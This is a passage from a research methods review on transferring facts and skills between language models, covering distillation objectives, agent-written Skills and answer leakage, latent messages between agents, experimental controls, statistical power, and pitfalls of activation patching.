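The main experiments used reverse KL. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B when Tang and Yang changed only the objective and the student still wrote the text. ToDi mixes forward and reverse KL.

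| Accuracy of Qwen3-4B (%) | New tables, from the fact teacher | New tree shapes, from the tree teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Reverse KL | 10.9 | 76.8 |
| Forward KL | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| ToDi | 64.3 | 86.4 |

In Gemma-2-2B, forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 32.95% to 94.10%. On-policy distillation can therefore teach facts, and the claim in the paper's title holds only for reverse KL.

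Tang and Yang attribute this effect to reverse KL weighting each error by the student's own probability. Suppose the teacher is certain that the next digit is 8 and the student gives it a probability of 0.01. The term for 8 is then about 4.6 under forward KL and −0.05 under reverse KL, so the omission itself has little effect on reverse KL. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because reverse KL still penalizes the student for every wrong digit the student favors. The students also spread their probability over several digits, so the right one probably had more than a negligible share.

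The learning rate may also matter. It was about 33 times lower in distillation than in teacher training, so a higher learning rate or longer training might transfer more facts even with reverse KL. All the runs used one random seed.

The design also doesn't show whether the skill was new. The models had probably seen nested brackets in their original training. Tang and Yang then trained the students on chains, where working from left to right succeeds, and one student without tree training failed by flattening a tree into a chain. Distillation may have taught the students to evaluate trees, or it may have undone a habit they had just learned from the chains. Testing the original models on nested expressions with familiar operations, before and after the chain training, would help distinguish these two explanations.

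Random tables are also unlike most facts, which connect to other things a model has learned. Tang and Yang therefore ran a smaller test on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026. The teacher scored 84.55%, but the student's score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. With a mathematics teacher, the student went from solving 35 of 201 competition problems it had not practiced on (17.41%) to solving 48 (23.88%). The fact teacher's student solved 39. The direction matches the synthetic result, but a nine-problem difference between the two students is weak evidence, and the gain could again be elicitation.

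### Keeping answers out of a written procedure

An agent can also write down how it solved a task and leave the instructions for another agent. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind that their company, Zep, sells. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted a set of tasks, and the system turned the successful runs into documents called Skills. Three weaker models then tried the same tasks with and without the Skills. The tasks came from a simulated bank's customer service (τ³-bench), programming with everyday apps (AppWorld) and office administration (EnterpriseOps-Gym). Across 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, Skills raised the pass rate by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

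A procedure written after solving a task can easily contain the solution. Chalef and colleagues took several precautions:

- *Isolation.* No agent could see the reference solutions, the hidden checks or the database identifiers. The weaker models had no web access, and in the office tasks Opus could not use the web, the shell or local files. The researchers also froze the Skills before testing.
- *Removing details.* The system replaced names and identifiers with placeholders and rejected Skills that still contained them.
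- *Scanning.* The researchers searched the office Skills for code and values from the hidden checks. They found only common words, the names of data fields and one service name that the tools show to the agent anyway.

These steps make it unlikely that the Skills contained text from the answer key, but the Skills could still include what Opus worked out for itself. A Skill based on a successful run can list the right actions in the right order, which is most of the answer when the Skill is used on the same task. The benchmark's checker also decided which runs counted as successes, so each Skill conveyed that its approach passes.

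In the bank tasks, some tools are missing from the agent's list, and the agent has to find their names in a collection of documents. Each name ends in a number that the agent can't guess. The Skills contained these names, so a receiver could skip the search, much as a model given the corrected line can skip finding the bug. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the names from that of the procedures. Changing the numbers after writing the Skills would separate the two, as long as the agent could still look up the new names.

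*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) isolated the writer more strictly. The writer was given the task and its environment but was never told whether a solution had passed the hidden tests. The researchers removed the benchmark's name and other identifying terms from the writer's web searches, and the writer checked its drafts with its own tests. On SkillsBench, a set of practical tasks, the resulting skills raised Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 43.6% and GPT 5.2's from 25.0% to 42.1%. The paper also reports that skills written by Opus, used unchanged, helped four weaker models.

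But the writer made the skills for the same tasks used in the test, and tried those tasks while revising its drafts, so it could have solved a task and put the solution in the skill. Hiding the answer key from the writer protects against a leaked key, but the writer can still pass its own answer to the reader. Testing the reader on tasks the writer has never seen addresses both problems.

### Skills on new tasks

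Chalef and colleagues say that their main benchmarks don't show a gain on new tasks, but their results allow a rough comparison between tasks that Opus had solved and other tasks. The ranges cover the different models and levels of reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | Tasks behind the first gain | Gain (points) | Comparison tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench | Opus passed all four attempts | +17.0 | Opus never passed | +0.6 |
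| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Opus passed | +11.0 to +18.2 | Opus failed | +2.0 to +5.6 |
| AppWorld | A Skill draws on this task's run | +5.9 to +22.2 | A Skill draws only on a similar task's run | −1.4 to +2.1, with one at +9.0 |

Tasks that Opus failed are probably hard for weaker models too, so the first two rows exaggerate how specific the Skills are. AppWorld gives a better comparison because it has three versions of each scenario with different details, and Opus solved nearly all of them. Each comparison task had a Skill based on another version of the same scenario. If that Skill had taught a general procedure, it should have helped there too, but mostly it didn't. The comparison tasks may have been easier, leaving less room for a gain, but the result looks more like reuse of a particular solution.

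This can go wrong, as in a scenario where one version asks for songs the user has liked *and* downloaded, and another asks for songs liked *or* downloaded. The system kept only one of the two rules in its Skill. In two of the nine combinations of model and effort, the receivers did worse on this scenario with Skills than without them.

ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, provides a direct test on new tasks. Qwen3-8B played 204 training games, and the system wrote 22 Skills from them. The same model then played 134 new games in rooms that weren't in the training games. With the Skills, its success rate rose 32.6 points, from 42.8% to 75.4%. In new games set in familiar rooms, the gain was only 16.4 points. Copying details of the old rooms would have helped more in familiar rooms than in new ones, so the Skills must have carried something more general.

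The Skills may have carried no more information than a good example would. In those runs, the prompt always included a solved game about putting an object somewhere, even when the task was to heat or clean something. When the researchers instead showed a solved game of the right type, the model scored 74.6% without any Skills, almost the same as it had scored with Skills in those runs. Adding Skills to the matching example raised the score by 8.2 points in new rooms and by 1.7 points in familiar rooms, where the interval includes zero.

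This meets the definition of capability transfer, since the Skills helped with games that the writer had not played. But the writer and the reader were the same model, and it could already carry out the steps when given them. For games about heating an object, success rose from 4% to 65%, probably because the Skill supplied the steps the game requires. For games with two objects, it fell from 41% to 37%. We might expect a longer prompt to help with every type of game, so the uneven results suggest that the content of the Skills mattered. Giving the model equally long Skills for the wrong type of game would be a better test.

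## Choosing controls for a new experiment

Giving the model equally long Skills for the wrong type of game would rule out the longer prompt as an explanation for the ALFWorld gain, but not other explanations. Every control in the earlier experiments also leaves some explanations open, so the right set of controls depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

### From a claim to a set of controls

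1. Write down the claim. Pick one question and work out the reply that each rival explanation predicts. If two explanations predict the same reply, change the question.
2. Build a baseline that lacks only the message and keeps the same prompts, number of agents and room for reasoning.
3. Replace the message with a well-formed one for another question. If several questions share a rule, use one message from the same rule and one from another.
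4. State the rule in the receiver's prompt, without a message, to find out what the receiver can already do.
5. Choose the layer, the strength of any vector and the scoring rule on separate questions.
6. Add a positive control, and use a small trial run to decide how many questions to ask.

Each row of the table below gives a control and a result. "Out" means the result rules out the explanation at the top of the column, "open" means the explanation could still account for the result, and "partly" means only some forms of the explanation could.

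| Control and result | Final answer copied | Partial result copied | Extra computation or disturbance | Output habit or format | Existing ability triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right message beats no message | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| It beats random numbers or padding of the same size | Open | Open | Partly | Open | Open |
| It beats the receiver's own message about the question | Open | Open | Out | Open | Open |
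| It beats a message for another question | Open | Open | Out | Out | Partly |
| It beats a message with only the final answer | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| A message for another question under the same rule beats no message | Out | Out | Open | Open | Open |
| That message also beats one for another rule | Out | Out | Out | Partly | Open |
| A copied state beats one from a different computation with the same answer | Out | Open | Out | Out | Open |
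| In a three-answer design, the reply is the one expected if only an input passed | Out | Out | Out | Out | Open |
| After the experimenter relabels the answers, the effect follows their meaning | Partly | Open | Open | Out | Open |
| The receiver fails when its prompt states the rule, but succeeds with the message | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly |

The last column stays open almost everywhere because every message relies on some skill in the receiver.

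The baseline in step 2 is easy to get wrong because a chain of agents can outperform a single agent even without sending latent thoughts. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 87.79% as a single agent and 90.07% in LatentMAS, but *LatentLens* (2026) found that the same chain scored 90.67% without the latent thoughts. Over seven tests, the averages were 77.06% for the single agent, 72.92% for LatentMAS and 79.16% for the chain without latent thoughts. These runs apparently used 20 latent steps, fewer than the 40 to 80 that Zou and colleagues found best, so a better setting might reduce the loss. Even so, the gain over a single agent isn't evidence that the latent thoughts help.

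Sending only the final answer seems a good control for whether reasoning adds anything, provided the experiment includes senders with wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B revise its answers to medical exam questions after reading either another agent's answer or its full reasoning. When the receiver was initially wrong and the sender right, the receiver corrected itself in 38.8% of cases with the answer alone and 80.2% with the reasoning. When the receiver was initially right and the sender wrong, it gave up its right answer in 19.8% of cases with the answer alone and 57.8% with the reasoning. It therefore followed right senders more often than wrong ones by 19 points with the answer alone and 22 points with the reasoning. Most of the apparent benefit of reasoning could be persuasion, which an experiment using only senders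 with right answers would have missed.

### An invented study of 400 questions

Suppose the sender has learned 100 rules of the form ax + b modulo 11, where a is never 0. Each rule has a made-up name that the receiver has never seen. The experimenter asks about four inputs for each rule, with questions such as "Apply rule K to 7."

| What the receiver gets | Accuracy | Right, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
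| No message | 12% | 48 |
| The message for this question | 81% | 324 |
| A message for another question under the same rule | 58% | 232 |
| A message for another rule | 13% | 52 |

The message for this question raises accuracy by 69 points, which the other two conditions split into three parts:

81 − 12 = (81 − 58) + (58 − 13) + (13 − 12), or 69 = 23 + 45 + 1.

As Cheng, Das and Ramnath note about a similar split, the parts need not come from separate processes inside the model.

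The 23 question-specific points are evidence that the message contained something useful for this question only, which could be the final answer, a partial result or a hint. The experimenter can check for copying by looking at the 168 wrong replies the model gave when it received a message written for another question under the same rule. With these rules, different inputs always have different answers, so an answer copied from another question's message is always wrong. If 92 of the wrong replies repeat the other question's answer, copying can explain all 23 points, because copying equally often would give 92 more right answers when the message fits the question.

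The 45 rule-specific points can't come from copying the answer or a partial result. They support the claim that the message contained information about the rule that the receiver could use on another input. This meets the definition of capability transfer, unless the message just lists the answers for all eleven inputs.

They may still come from elicitation. To check, the experimenter can state each rule in the question and send no message. If the receiver then scores 58% or more, it was already able to apply such rules, and the message only had to identify the right one.

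Letting the receiver try many times is a poor check here, because a receiver that guesses among eleven outputs has a 95% chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts. Requiring it to answer all four questions about a rule correctly in the same attempt lowers that chance to about 0.2%.

To provide evidence of a new ability, an experiment would need a receiver that fails even when several differently worded prompts state the rule. After getting a message that explains how to reduce modulo 11, the receiver would also have to apply other stated rules that the message doesn't mention.

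The 1-point generic gain is only four questions, and it may combine a benefit with a harm. A receiver that follows a mismatched message will apply the wrong rule and be right only by coincidence. This happened in the slot task of Gazzaev and colleagues, where Dream-7B scored 9.8% without a message and 0.0% with mismatched ones. Extra computation can't help much when the receiver doesn't have the rule, but it might help once the message has supplied it. Some of the 45 points could therefore depend on a generic benefit. An experimenter could measure that benefit by stating the rule in the question and adding an unrelated message of the same length.

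### How many questions are enough

When two conditions use the same questions, only the questions that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong show which condition is better. If p is the share of such questions, d the difference in accuracy and n the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is √((p − d²)/n). The table assumes that p is 15% and d is 5 points.

| | 60 questions | 500 questions |
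|---|---|---|
| Right only in the first condition | 6 | 50 |
| Right only in the second condition | 3 | 25 |
| 95% interval for the difference, in points | −4.7 to 14.7 | 1.6 to 8.4 |
| Smallest true difference the study would detect 80% of the time, in points | 14.0 | 4.9 |

With 60 questions, the 5-point difference comes from nine questions that split 6 to 3. Nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about half the time. With 500 questions, the same difference would rarely arise by chance.

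The last row uses the method in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which puts the smallest detectable difference at about 2.8 × √(p/n). The disagreement rate p depends on which conditions are being compared, so estimating it requires a trial run. Some comparisons in that paper had rates of only 2.5 to 7.5%. With 500 questions, the smallest detectable difference would be 2.8 points at a rate of 5% and 6.9 points at a rate of 30%.

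Showing that a difference is negligible takes more data. For an equivalence test with a margin of 2.8 points and 15% disagreement, the formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,180 questions. That number is meant to give the test an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference, but the chance is only 60% because the test has to rule out a difference of 2.8 points or more in both directions. An 80% chance requires about 1,640 questions.

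*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) distinguishes between uncertainty due to the choice of questions and variation that remains once the questions are fixed. Running the same 500 questions five times reduces only the second kind, so it is not equivalent to adding new questions.

Related questions cause a similar problem. In the invented study, the 23-point difference would have a margin of error of at most 7.3 points if all 400 questions were independent. But if the answers to the four questions about each rule were always all right or all wrong, the study would have only 100 independent observations, and the margin could reach 14.6 points. The experimenter should therefore resample whole rules when computing the confidence interval, as Li, Yang and colleagues did with groups of related cases.

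### Floors, ceilings and null results

A receiver that scores 96% alone can gain at most 4 points from a message. A message that corrected half its errors would add 2 points, and a study with 500 questions and 5% disagreement would fail to detect that gain more than half the time. Harm is also hard to detect when the receiver already scores near chance. The receiver in the invented study scores 12% alone and would score about 9% by guessing, so a misleading message can't lower its accuracy much unless it leads to systematically wrong answers.

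On a good task, the receiver does badly alone but well when it gets the needed information as text. The private-facts task that Cheng, Das and Ramnath used on LatentMAS is close to ideal.

Finding no effect could mean that the message held nothing useful, but it could also result from a broken insertion, a receiver that couldn't use the information, or a score already at its floor or ceiling. A positive control helps to rule out these other causes. It should use the same receiver, insertion point and scoring as the experiment, and its expected effect should be about as large as the one the experimenter is looking for, because a study that detects a 75-point effect may still miss a 3-point one.

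The positive control has to be about as difficult as the real test. The function vector that Quirke used, for example, worked only when the prompt left the comparison unspecified, so its success doesn't show that a patch could override an explicit request. If the positive control fails, a null result in the real test is inconclusive.

### Patches that use an unusual route

Even a well-controlled patch may change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so the first has no effect. The second is always 0, so the output equals x and normally depends on the input only through the third.

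Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, which gives the states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The experimenter patches only the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The target state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the patch didn't change the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. The first number has no effect on the output, but patching along this direction turns the difference in that number into a change in the second, which does affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this a *dormant pathway*.

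They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the store. They trained a direction inside one multilayer perceptron so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the perceptron's whole internal state strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

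Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. The GPT-2 patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several components can contribute to one decision.

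Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject the third number in the small network, the one that carries the input. When they remove the part of that direction that the output ignores, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But it falls only because they leave the remaining direction shorter than unit length. At unit length, which the original definition of patching requires, the output is 5 again. The mixed direction also passes the test at unit length, so the small network doesn't show whether the test can distinguish the mixed direction from the third number.

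Their stronger objection is to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may transfer only the source's answer. Anyone who trains a patch should therefore test it on pairs that were not used in training.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of any learned part of a state with the effect of the whole state at the same place. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects approximately add up to the effect of the whole. The sum is exact in the small network, where the mixed direction adds 4 to the output, the third number adds 4, and the remaining direction subtracts 4, for a total of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have an opposing effect. In most of their tests, learned directions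 had larger effects than the whole state, and most of the excess disappeared when the training no longer rewarded the largest possible effect. The comparison would flag the GPT-2 direction, but not the one in the small network, where the part and the whole both add 4.

### States the model would not produce

Patching part of a state can create a combination that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found that several common methods produce such unnatural states. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways.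 Copying a whole state avoids this problem, though the state may still be unusual next to the target prompt's other states.

The claim being tested determines whether an experiment needs states that the model normally produces. An engineer who only wants a vector that improves answers can use an unnatural state if it works on new questions, but a researcher who claims that the model normally adds numbers in a certain way needs evidence from states it normally produces.

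Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones doesn't reliably show whether the patch succeeded through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful patches depended on them. On a pronoun task, common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying those patches. Limiting later neurons to their usual ranges worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but often failed when only the combination of their values was unusual.

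In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. Hidden pathways may therefore be uncommon in ordinary patching, though this check would miss many of them.

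Patching one component at a time has another limit. Suppose patching head B lowers a score from 2.0 to 1.5, and changing an earlier head A, with B's output held fixed, lowers it to 1.2. If B's effect stays the same after A changes, doing both should give 0.7. Kadu and colleagues measure the departure from this prediction as

T = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither),

where Y is the score in each run. Ordinary patching omits the run with both changes and usually also the run that changes A while holding B fixed.

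In their GPT-2 experiment, B's effect was usually stable, but the largest departure in a typical run was 17.4% of B's usual effect. They also found that comparisons need matching patch strengths. When one set of patches covered a wider range than the other, 105 of 185 runs appeared to show a weakness in joint patching. Matching the ranges reduced this number to 9.

### What a paper may claim

Each claim below applies only to the models, tasks and insertion points in the experiment.

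| Pattern of results | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The right message beats no message, with no other control | The system is more accurate with the message. |
| Messages for other questions and other tasks help just as much | Adding a message helps, but there is no evidence that its content matters. |
| The right message beats a mismatched one, but not no message | The receiver uses the message's content, but the message brings no benefit. |
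| The right message beats both, and a mismatched one does no better than no message | The receiver benefits from information about this question, possibly the answer. |
| A message for another question under the same rule beats one for another rule | The message conveys information about the rule that the receiver can use on new inputs. |
| The same, and the receiver also succeeds when its prompt states the rule | The message identifies a rule that the receiver could already apply. |
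| The receiver fails with several prompts that state the rule, then applies the method in the message to other rules | The message gives the receiver an ability that it did not show before. |
| A patch produces the source's answer, with no same-answer control | Copying this state can change the output. |
| A patch produces the expected combined answer on new pairs, and more often than the controls do | The state can supply this value to later computation. |
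| No effect, with a suitable positive control and a narrow interval | Any effect of this intervention is probably smaller than the interval's limit. |
| No effect, and the positive control is missing or fails | The experiment is inconclusive. |

In the invented study, the messages raised accuracy from 12% to 81%, and messages for other inputs under the same rule raised it to 58%. A paper could conclude from these results that the messages conveyed usable information about the rules. It could not claim that the messages taught the receiver arithmetic modulo 11 unless it also included the test in which the prompt states the rule.
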